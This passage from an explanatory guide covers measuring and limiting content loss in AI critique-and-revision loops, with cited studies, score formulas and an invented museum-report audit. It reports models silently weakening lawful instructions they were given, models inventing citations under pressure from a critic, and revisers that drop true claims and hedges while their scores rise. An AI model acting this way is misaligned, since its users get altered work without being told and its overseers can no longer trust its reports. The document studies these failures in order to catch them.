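Here $P_{\text{intent}}$ is 1 if the revision $y$ completely preserves the intent of the original $x$, and 0 otherwise. $\text{Lev}(x,y)$ is the edit distance between the two texts, counted in characters. The harmonic mean of attribution $A$ and preservation $P$ gives a combined score:

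$$F = \frac{2AP}{A+P}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a reviser can't make up for destroying the text by supporting what remains. Gao and colleagues compared three editors on answers written by PaLM, a Google model of the time. (For LaMDA, a chatbot model, the starting score is lower because it retrieved its own evidence.)

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined score |
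|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

EFEC scored highest on attribution, partly because it often cut a passage down to one sentence. One passage named the head of an Indian pay commission and gave the years of the commission's creation and report. EFEC kept only the year of creation and scored 100% for attribution and 0% for preservation. RARR kept the whole passage and corrected the year of the report.

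A combined score is hard to interpret without the score for leaving the text unchanged. An editor that returned every passage unchanged, with RARR's evidence, would score 35.4 for attribution and 100 for preservation, which gives a combined score of 52.3. RARR scores less than five points higher than that, and EFEC scores far lower.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) tested a correction method on 100 news summaries. The summaries scored 81 for factuality before correction and 82 after. The corrected score is 22 points higher than that of a version of RARR, but the RARR score comes from an earlier paper.

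When used in audits, the preservation score also has a weakness, because it rewards a reviser for keeping false sentences and penalises large corrections, even necessary ones. Counting how many of the original's true claims survive avoids both problems.

### Scores that reward completeness

Another way to penalise omission is to add recall, which measures how much of the expected content a text covers. If a text makes $T$ claims and $S$ of them are supported, a common version is

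$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

where $P$ now stands for precision, the share of claims that are supported, and $K$ is the number of supported claims a good text should contain. With $K = 20$, the text in the example scores 0.75 before revision. It scores 0.86 if the reviser deletes only the false claims, 0.57 if the reviser also deletes seven true ones, and 1 if the reviser corrects everything. Unlike accuracy, this score distinguishes all three revisions.

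Choosing $K$ is difficult. Researchers often use the median number of claims in answers from a group of models, but Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, point out that the right number depends on the question and the detail the reader wants. They instead collect facts from outside sources and check which ones the text covers, giving each fact $k$ a weight $w_k$ based on its relevance and importance:

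$$R_w = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the text covers the fact and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor can use the true claims in the original as the facts. Suppose five of the 15 true claims are central, with a weight of 1, and ten are minor, with a weight of 0.2. A revision that keeps eight claims scores 80% if it keeps all the central ones and 23% if it keeps none.

A recall score that only counts supported claims can also hide lost content, because a text can replace that content with true statements about something else. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded both accuracy and detail, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. They added a reward for relevance and reported that the trained model made fewer errors while giving more detail.

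In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward in a much shorter training run and still found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies. They tested five training methods, and removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. A claim list avoids this weakness because an irrelevant new fact cannot make up for a missing old one.

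*FactCorrector* shows how much a revision loop can lose while its scores improve. It splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence for and against each one, and has a model revise the answer. The loop stops when precision reaches a set level or no longer rises. With Llama 3.3 70B, average precision on a set of explanatory answers rose from 0.78 to 0.97, and recall at a fixed $K$ also rose slightly.

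People then checked 30 corrected answers from the dataset the team built with this method. The original answers averaged 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. FactCorrector fixed 67% of the false claims, about 1.6 per answer, but lost or changed 28% of the true ones, about 1.2 per answer. A fixed-$K$ recall score can miss this damage because new supported claims replace the lost ones in the count.

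Another test is to run the loop on a few texts already checked and found correct, and count how many it alters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave several correction systems 100 true claims, each with some evidence for it and some against it. A judge model judged that FactCorrector left the meaning unchanged in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on the model it used, compared with 20% to 41% for an older system called CRITIC.

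### Testing whether the critique caused the improvement

As the patent applications showed, a text can improve without help from the critic. Three comparisons can help to separate the effect of the critique from that of a second attempt or a general instruction to revise:

- **A fresh answer:** the model receives the original task again but does not see the draft.
- **A revision without critique:** the model sees the draft and an instruction to improve it.
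- **A revision with an irrelevant critique:** the model sees the draft and comments that the critic wrote about a different text.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested revision without a critique and with an irrelevant one in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Qwen3 8B revised the same drafts for writing tasks with different kinds of feedback, and a model judge scored the results. The original drafts averaged 72.33.

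| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different draft | 0.55 |
| An ordinary critic's comments on this draft | 1.49 |
| A trained critic's comments on this draft | 2.78 |

Although the ordinary critic, gpt-oss-120B, was much larger than the reviser, revising without any critique produced almost two-thirds of the gain that revising with its comments did. Revising without critique produced about one-third of the gain from the critic that Kim and colleagues had trained to help this particular reviser. Comments that the trained critic had written for another text helped less than no critique at all.

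Whether a critique helps depends on more than its quality. When Kim and colleagues replaced an 8B Qwen critic with a 32B one, a judge rated the critiques slightly higher, but the smaller revisers followed them less closely. The larger critic's feedback tended to require more complicated changes.

A fair comparison also gives each method the same number of attempts. In a test of AI agents, *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compares eight revisions guided by a critic with eight new attempts made without one. Comparing the best of eight revisions with a single new attempt would favour revision even if the critic were useless.

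A comparison of revisers should give them all the same starting draft. In word-count tests by Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was 43 to 77 percentage points higher than those of other small models. All the models started from identical drafts, so the gap came from how they revised.

These comparisons require a set of texts because chance affects the result for any single text too much. With one text, the auditor can at least match each change to a comment and mark the changes that no comment explains.

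### When revision is no better than a fresh answer

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revising an answer with writing a fresh one. People and models answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and decided, without new evidence, whether to keep or change it. The earlier answer could be their own, another person's or another model's.

The study used three tasks:

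- Guess the rating from 1 to 10 that accompanied each of 908 film reviews.
- Choose which of four explanations best fits a given answer to a maths question (709 questions).
- Answer 250 questions about the order and timing of events.

The main experiments used five models from 2024 and early 2025. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise, about five per question.

Tao and colleagues measured the information gained from revision by how much more likely the model became to give the right answer. If $p_1$ is the share of repeated runs with the right answer before revision and $p_2$ is the share after it, the gain in bits is

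$$\Delta I = \log_2 p_2 - \log_2 p_1$$

For example, going from five correct runs out of ten to eight gains 0.68 bits, and dropping from five to four loses 0.32 bits. For the film ratings, the formula is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(\text{MSE}_1/\text{MSE}_2)$, where MSE is the average squared distance from the correct rating. The paper acknowledges that these measures only restate accuracy and error on a common scale.

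To separate the effect of revising from that of answering a second time, the researchers also had the models answer again without seeing their earlier answers. They ran each version ten times. In the table, a lower error is better for film ratings, and a higher percentage is better for the other tasks.

| Model | Film rating error: fresh answer | Film rating error: revision | Maths: fresh answer | Maths: revision | Events: fresh answer | Events: revision |
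|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.75 | 1.88 | 73.8% | 74.2% | 47.1% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.97 | 2.24 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 | 2.05 | 82.9% | 80.9% | 53.0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.74 | 2.01 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 54.0% | 53.6% |

Revision made every model worse at rating films and made almost no difference on the other tasks. The paper states that revision never produced a significant improvement over a fresh answer, but Claude's gain on the questions about events, four or five questions out of 250, did pass the study's significance test.

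The researchers also extended the maths task to five passes, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Any gain came almost entirely from the first revision, and was clear only when a weaker model saw a stronger model's answer. Two newer models scored lower on the maths task after revising: GPT-5 mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% after one revision, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

Tao and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of new information. A model produces its first answer from the question and what it already knows, so showing it that answer tells it nothing more about the right answer. If $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the right answer and $\hat{y}_1$ the model's first answer, then $I(y^*;\hat{y}_1 \mid x) = 0$. A compiler error or a figure from the museum's records would be new information.

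This argument explains why revision may not help, but it doesn't prove that it can't. A second look can reveal an arithmetic slip without any new evidence. The people in the study also received no new information, yet their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on the maths task and from 38% to 40% on the questions about events, and their rating errors fell by 18%. The mathematics therefore doesn't make the lack of improvement inevitable, and the result is a finding about these models and instructions.

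Other results suggest that the models could partly detect their mistakes but often failed to correct them. On the maths task, they changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of them, Claude 37%, and the other two models 17%. GPT-4o corrected 33%, the rate expected from guessing among the three remaining choices. Telling the models which answers were right helped more consistently, since they then kept at least 97% of those answers. A critic may be useful partly because it identifies what the reviser should not change.

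The instructions caused some of the harm. They presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers told models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and did less damage, though revision still hurt on average. None of the tasks involved revising a long text, where a second pass could improve structure or clarity.

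There is also some evidence that self-criticism can help. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a critique step raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 maths problems. The step also helped in most of the other settings tested, though some of these gains were only a couple of problems. Each loop has to be tested to see whether its critic helps.

### Using an independent judge and a human sample

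A judge is independent if it took no part in the revision loop and the reviser never saw its scores. It should assess the text in a new session, because a judge that shares the author's history can also share the author's mistakes. Using a different model as the judge is safer still. The judge should receive the original, the claim list and the final text, and check one claim at a time.

Fake revisions can test whether the judge is trustworthy. Kruthof checked the scoring in EditPropBench with programs that returned the text unchanged, returned an empty document, cut off most of the text, or inserted hedges without fixing anything. A judge that gives any of these outputs a good score is unsuitable for the audit.

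People should then check a random sample, including texts that the judge approved, because those are the ones in which it may have missed an omission. Finding no losses in a small sample is weak evidence. If the true loss rate is $p$, the chance of finding no losses in $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

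For 30 items, the limit is about 10%. The table gives the limits for other sample sizes at 95% confidence.

| Items checked | Highest plausible loss rate if none shows a loss | Highest plausible loss rate if one shows a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

An estimate of how often a loop loses content should treat each whole text as one item. Claims from the same text are not independent, since a reviser that drops a paragraph loses several of them at once. Checking thirty claims from one report therefore gives little evidence about how the loop will handle the next report. To decide whether one important report is safe to publish, a person should check all its important claims instead of a sample.

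Comparing two loops takes many more texts. If one loop damages 10% of texts and the other 5%, an auditor needs roughly 430 texts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a large sample leaves some uncertainty. Kruthof had a model look for descriptions that depend on a number, such as "large-scale", in 199 recent research papers. The model found them in 74 papers, or 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 44%.

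Raters should not know which version came from the loop. Kim and colleagues compared models trained with different critics on 50 writing tasks. Three raters independently compared each pair of answers, in random order and without seeing the automatic scores, and could call a tie. This design works for judging overall quality. To detect lost content, raters also need the claim list, since they may prefer a text that reads well and not notice what is missing.

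### A completed audit

In this invented case, the museum's report had 18 claims. The critic flagged five and passed the report after three rounds. One more claim, about a "surge in visits", depended on a flagged figure. The other 12 were true, but the reviser deleted two of them, which said that school visits fell by 6% and that the visitor counts for two weeks were estimates. It also removed "probably" from the claim that free entry probably attracted more first-time visitors.

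| Check | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged: visits rose by 40% | Corrected to 14%, which matches the ticket records | Accept |
| Flagged: most new visitors live outside the city centre | Newly supported by a postcode survey, which the auditor checked | Accept |
| Flagged: free entry raised café sales | Qualified: the café also opened for longer | Accept |
| Flagged: no other museum has tried free entry | Deleted; the claim was false and needed no replacement | Accept |
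| Flagged: the scheme paid for itself | Reworded as "financially sustainable", but the accounts show a loss of £90,000 | Correct it |
| Dependent claim: the "surge in visits" | Still based on the old figure of 40% | Change "surge" to "rise" |
| The other 12 claims | Nine kept, two deleted, one without its hedge | Restore the two claims and "probably" |
| New claims | One: visitors welcomed the scheme (no source) | Find a source or delete it |
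| Incorporation rate | 4 of 5 requests, or 80% | One fault remains |
| Break rate from the original | 3 of 12 claims, or 25% | Too high to publish |
| Control comparisons on 40 other reports | Average gain out of 10: fresh answer 0.4, no critique 0.5, irrelevant critique 0.4, real critique 1.3 | Keep the critic |
| Independent judge | Found both deletions but missed the lost "probably" | Have a person check hedges |
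| Human check of 30 other reports that passed | Four had lost an important claim: 13%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 30% | Keep auditing every report |
| Verdict | Partly repaired, with new damage | Make the six changes, then check all the claims again |

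## Running a revision loop so that less is lost

The museum report lost two true claims and a "probably" before it passed. An audit can restore what was lost, but the design of the loop affects how much is lost in the first place. Whoever sets up the loop decides how the reviser makes changes, what it sees, what it may not change, which model it is and how many rounds it gets. The safest approach is to ask for local edits and reject any that damage the claim list. The evidence for most of the other choices comes from small tests.

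### Whole rewrites or local edits

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, built a system that revises machine-learning papers to raise the number of citations it predicts for them. The reviser copies out each passage to be changed and writes a replacement, which a program then puts in its place. The team chose this method because the reviser tended to shorten papers drastically when it wrote them out in full. The method also lets the program block edits to tables of results.

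People with machine-learning experience compared 364 revised papers with the originals without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the revision in 79% of cases, but they judged quality and didn't check whether every claim was kept. According to the paper, the reviser may have altered technical details despite its instructions. The main experiments don't compare local edits with full rewrites, so they don't show how much loss the method prevents.

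Local edits had a modest advantage over full rewrites in two direct comparisons. *MemMend* (2026) tested the two methods on a system that revised answers to 886 questions about stored memories. The patched answers shared slightly more words with the reference answers (0.8 points on average), but a model judge's scores showed no clear difference.

*Reviser* (2026) compares very small models trained to edit text with ones trained to rewrite it. The rewriters did the most damage when the task was to make biased wording neutral. They scored 49.0 and 57.2 on a measure that rewards both good changes and keeping the right words, while the editors scored 66.5 and 68.7. Leaving the text untouched would have scored 69.1, so the editors' advantage came mainly from changing less. The rewriters were better at correcting grammar.

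Local edits don't suit every task. In MR DRE, an edit plan nearly halved the damage from content requests but helped much less with format requests. The file and code tools that Laban and colleagues tried didn't help, and models using them processed two to five times as much input. Microsoft cautions that these simplified tools do not represent production systems.

Search-and-replace edits can cause errors of their own. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) replayed 97 known edits as search-and-replace commands, and 11 failed because the search text occurred more than once and the program changed the wrong place. A loop can avoid this by rejecting any edit whose search text is not unique. The format is still attractive because the commands are short. In one set of 31 edits, a command averaged 45 tokens, compared with 695 for a full rewrite.

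In *PatchWrite*, Yang (2026) tested a tool that lets the reviser replace one block of up to 40 lines in a scientific paper. Qwen3.7 Plus had to repair 24 short articles, each with eight different planted faults, one at a time. The tool accepted 75% of the model's edits. In the rest, the model had tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format did not allow. After Yang added an instruction to comment out the line instead, the tool accepted every edit, and the share of all faults fixed rose from 70% to 85%.

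Even these small edits needed checking. In the first run, a sentence unrelated to the fault survived in only 136 of the 144 accepted edits. Yang reports that whole-section rewriting changed that sentence in all 192 cases, but this isn't evidence about real models, because Yang scripted the change. When an edit fails, the tool rewrites the whole section instead. Anyone using such a fallback should count how often it runs, since it brings back the risk that local editing was meant to avoid.

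### What the reviser sees

Giving the reviser the original and the user's brief in every round lets it restore lost content, but there is little experimental evidence on how much this helps.

In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 revise 48 invented social-media posts. In one condition, the model received only the post and the requested change. In the other, it also received the original brief, a brand profile and notes on the style of earlier posts. The average preservation score was 4.46 out of 5 without the extra material and 4.75 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the study's other comparisons.

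The gain may also have little to do with preservation. The score was the lowest of five ratings, and the rating for how well the model carried out the request rose by the same amount. Both conditions received full marks for preserving facts. The test covered only one round, so the draft was itself the original and nothing had yet been lost. Supplying the original should help most in later rounds, which the study did not test.

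Giving the reviser the brief, the original and the claim list in every round makes the prompt longer. Irrelevant files lowered scores in DELEGATE-52, so it makes sense to include little else. The claim list has to be up to date, or the reviser may copy an old error back from the original.

A model can also depart from a brief it has in front of it. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, and counted how often they weakened or altered an instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. The test did not involve a revision loop, but it is a reason to check the first draft against the brief before using it as the original, because a careful reviser will preserve any unwanted change the draft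 already contains.

### Locking content

An operator can forbid the reviser to change certain content. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested this in *Paper Pilot* with three invented, suitably hedged paragraphs of research results. They asked two models to make each paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal", with or without rules that tied every claim to the supplied evidence. A program counted a revision as drifting if it added an unsupported number, added promotional or comparative words, or removed hedges.

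| Model and instructions | Promotional or comparative words added | Hedges removed | Revisions that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no rules | 54 | 96 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini, with rules | 0 | 29 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2, no rules | 2 | 55 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2, with rules | 0 | 11 | 9 of 15 |

All 45 revisions drifted without the rules. About six in ten still drifted with them, although the number of lost hedges fell by 70% for GPT-4o mini and 80% for GPT-5.2.

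Jha and colleagues call these results preliminary. Each model revised the same three paragraphs repeatedly, so the rates could differ considerably for other texts. A request for "compelling" prose also invites stronger claims, and a milder request might do less damage. On the other hand, the program did not check for deleted claims, so it may have missed some losses.

Models can also break the rules in a prompt when a critic keeps objecting. In another of the team's tests, the models had to write about six topics but could cite only four supplied papers, which covered four of the topics. Under the rules, they nearly always marked the other two as gaps. The researchers then told them that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini broke the rule for 26 of 36 gaps, sometimes by inventing citations, while GPT-5.2 broke it for 2 of 24. A critic that treats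 every acknowledged gap as a fault could put the same pressure on a reviser, so the critic's instructions should list the gaps it has to accept.

Having a program enforce the lock is safer. Yang's tool rejects an edit if it cites a source that isn't in the bibliography or reports a result that isn't in the experiment's log. This stops invented numbers, but this kind of check can miss two real numbers that have been swapped, and it doesn't protect hedges. In the Harwick traffic report, it would block a change from 18% to 28% but allow the reviser to delete "probably". A list of phrases that must stay in particular sentences would protect the hedge.

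Locks take time to prepare, and a strict one will reject some harmless rewording. Locks also preserve mistakes, so if the critic shows that a locked figure is wrong, someone has to check the evidence and unlock it.

### Whether the author should revise its own draft

Models can be too generous when they score their own work, but Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no clear sign that this makes them reluctant to correct it. They used 85 drafts that each broke a simple rule, for example by leaving out a required word, and prepared one small edit for each. A program confirmed that the edit fixed the fault without breaking any other rule. Then the model that had written the draft and a different model in a new conversation each decided whether to accept the edit.

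The authors rejected 15.3% of the correct edits, and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-percentage-point difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 12.9 points lower for the authors to 2.7 points higher. The authors cited a specific flaw in the edit for 38 of their 39 rejections and a preference for the original for the other one.

The choice of fresh model seems to matter more than whether the judge wrote the draft. The four author models rejected 14% to 18% of the edits to their own drafts, while fresh models rejected 9% to 44%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. A stricter model that replaces the author could therefore reject more good advice.

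This experiment used mid-range models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and faults that a program could check. Models may be more resistant to changing their own arguments or style. The result is compatible with evidence that models miss their own errors, because here the fault had already been found and the model only had to accept a solution. It suggests that a separate critic is more useful than a separate reviser when the changes are small and specific. In MR DRE, though, a separate reviser did reduce the damage to long research reports.

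In an earlier version of the experiment, the models saw several similar edits for each draft and accepted only about 44% of the correct ones. In about half the rejections, they said that another edit had already dealt with the problem. When they saw one edit per draft, they accepted 84%. A loop with several critics should therefore merge duplicate comments before passing them on.

### When to start again

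A bad draft can make a model's next attempt worse, even when the model has identified the draft as bad. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models reasoning problems, with or without wrong solutions in the prompt. They told the models to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

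| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The stronger models lost much less, and GPT-5 lost nothing on problems from one of the three other competitions tested. Newer models may be even more robust. Labelling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect for the weaker models. In a number puzzle, their new attempts remained structurally closer to the wrong solution than attempts made without it.

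When GPT-OSS 20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell. When it wrote several independent answers and the researchers took the most common one, accuracy rose with the number of answers. Correct drafts generally helped, so whether to revise or to write new answers independently depends on how good the current draft is.

Cheng and colleagues also tried cleaning up the wrong solution before the model used it. In one version, the model first wrote a general plan and then kept only the steps of the earlier solution that it judged correct and useful. On a set of hard science questions, this raised GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 17% to 44%, close to its 47% with no earlier solution. This method at least doubled the computation, and solving the problem from scratch would have been simpler and slightly more accurate.

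These results don't transfer directly to prose. Voting requires answers that can match, and two reports rarely do. An operator could generate several reports and have an independent judge choose one, but each extra draft takes as much compute as the first. A new draft can also omit good content from the old one, as happened when GPT-4.1 rewrote its research reports almost from scratch. Sabharwal and colleagues point out that the LangChain agent they tested is designed to start over, repeating its whole process of planning, research and writing every time.

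Starting again makes most sense when the main argument or structure is wrong. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) tested ways to update news summaries as later reports arrived. Local repairs improved the summaries, especially when a figure or someone's status had changed. But writing a new summary worked best overall, because many of the later reports changed the account of the whole event. The model should still get the claim list when it starts again, so that it doesn't have to rediscover what the old draft got right.

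### How many rounds to run

Most of the improvement tends to come in the early rounds. In *GIER* (Dewri, 2025), GPT-4.1 criticised and revised its answers for five rounds, using written descriptions of possible faults. One task was to explain whether a scientific abstract supported a claim, and another was to pick the sentences of a privacy policy that answered a question. Each task had 100 examples. Recall is the share of the relevant evidence or sentences that the model included, and precision is the share of its chosen sentences that were relevant.

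| Version | Recall, scientific claims | Recall, privacy questions | Precision, privacy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 74% | 45% | 68% |
| Round 1 | 80% | 52% | 61% |
| Round 2 | 84% | 58% | 57% |
| Round 3 | 86% | 63% | 54% |
| Round 4 | 86% | 65% | 54% |
| Round 5 | 85% | 66% | 53% |

Nearly all the gains came in the first three rounds. So did the fall in precision, as the model added sentences that didn't answer the question. It also answered more questions that the policy did not cover, rising from 21 of 50 at first to 33 by the end. The written faults included straying from the topic, but also leaving out relevant information. When Dewri removed the second, precision was 36% higher in relative terms. A critic that checks for completeness can therefore lead the model to add material that the reader doesn't need.

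The study used a fixed number of rounds. A stopping rule based on the size of the edits can detect when a text has settled, but not whether it is still correct. A better rule compares the next round's likely gains with its likely losses.

Suppose a text meets 12 criteria, and the critic makes one request that the reviser has a 90% chance of fulfilling. The round adds 0.9 criteria on average. If the break rate is $b$, it also loses $12b$. The round pays only if

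$$12b < 0.9, \quad \text{so} \quad b < 7.5\%$$

With $m$ criteria already met and $k$ requests, each with a probability $p$ of success, the limit is

$$b < \frac{kp}{m}$$

The limit gets stricter as the text improves. With 30 criteria met and one request left, the limit is 3%. Chen and colleagues measured break rates well above 7.5% for content requests, even with their remedies.

The calculation treats every break as a complete loss and gives all criteria the same weight. If a typical break removes only half of a criterion's value, the first limit doubles from 7.5% to 15%. If breaks are complete losses but the request matters only a fifth as much as the average criterion, the limit falls from 7.5% to 1.5%, so a small change of format rarely justifies another full rewrite. If the request is instead to correct a dangerous error that matters five times as much as the average criterion, the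 limit rises to 37.5%.

### Why bundling requests can help

Every round can damage existing content, so it can be better to make several requests at once. Suppose the critic has three requests, each with a 90% chance of success, and every round breaks 10% of the criteria already met. The text again starts with 12 criteria met.

| Procedure | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
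| One request per round | 11.7 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| All three requests in one round | 13.5 | – | – |

Making the three requests separately leaves the text worse than it was at the start, while making them together improves it, assuming they are as easy to fulfil together as one at a time. Even if the combined round broke more content, it would still be the better choice until its break rate reached about 29%. In MR DRE, break rates fell when the user named several missing points at once.

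However, smaller steps did better in a test on a different kind of material. In *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026), an AI coding agent improved the software around a voice assistant. The assistant scored 47.1 at first, 57.4 after one revision based on all the test cases, and 61.9 after ten revisions that worked through the cases in order. The second method allowed ten times as many revisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bundling the cases together.

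Bundling requests also makes a bad revision harder to undo, because the good and bad changes arrive together. A reasonable compromise is to send all the requests in one round but have the reviser return a separate local edit for each. The operator can then reject one edit and keep the others. Requests that affect the same passage still have to share one edit.

### Keeping the best version and rolling back

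The last draft is not always the best one, so the loop should save every version. Saved text takes almost no storage, and restoring it can be completely reliable. *ECHO* (2026), a system for editing presentations, restored a file byte for byte after 445 edits.

Choosing the best version is harder. *APRES* runs for up to 120 rounds and continues from the version with the highest score. If that score comes from the critic in the loop, the highest-scoring version may be the one that benefited most from the critic's mistakes. An independent judge should make the final choice, using the claim list as well as overall quality. A semantic judge inside the loop can catch some errors earlier, but its approval is weaker evidence once the reviser has changed the text to get it.

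The loop can also test each new draft before accepting it. The voice-assistant project kept a change only if it passed both a test of improvement and a separate "protection gate", and otherwise continued with the previous version. For a report, the second test could check that no important claim on the list has disappeared, changed or lost its hedge. If the draft fails, the reviser gets one chance to restore the missing content, and if that doesn't work, the loop goes back to the previous draft.

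Testing every draft like this means checking the whole claim list each round, and a false alarm can make the loop discard a good revision. Rollback also protects only against losses that the check detects. If a person can't check every round, the operator can have a program compare names, numbers and required phrases each time, and have a person check only the version that the loop is about to deliver.
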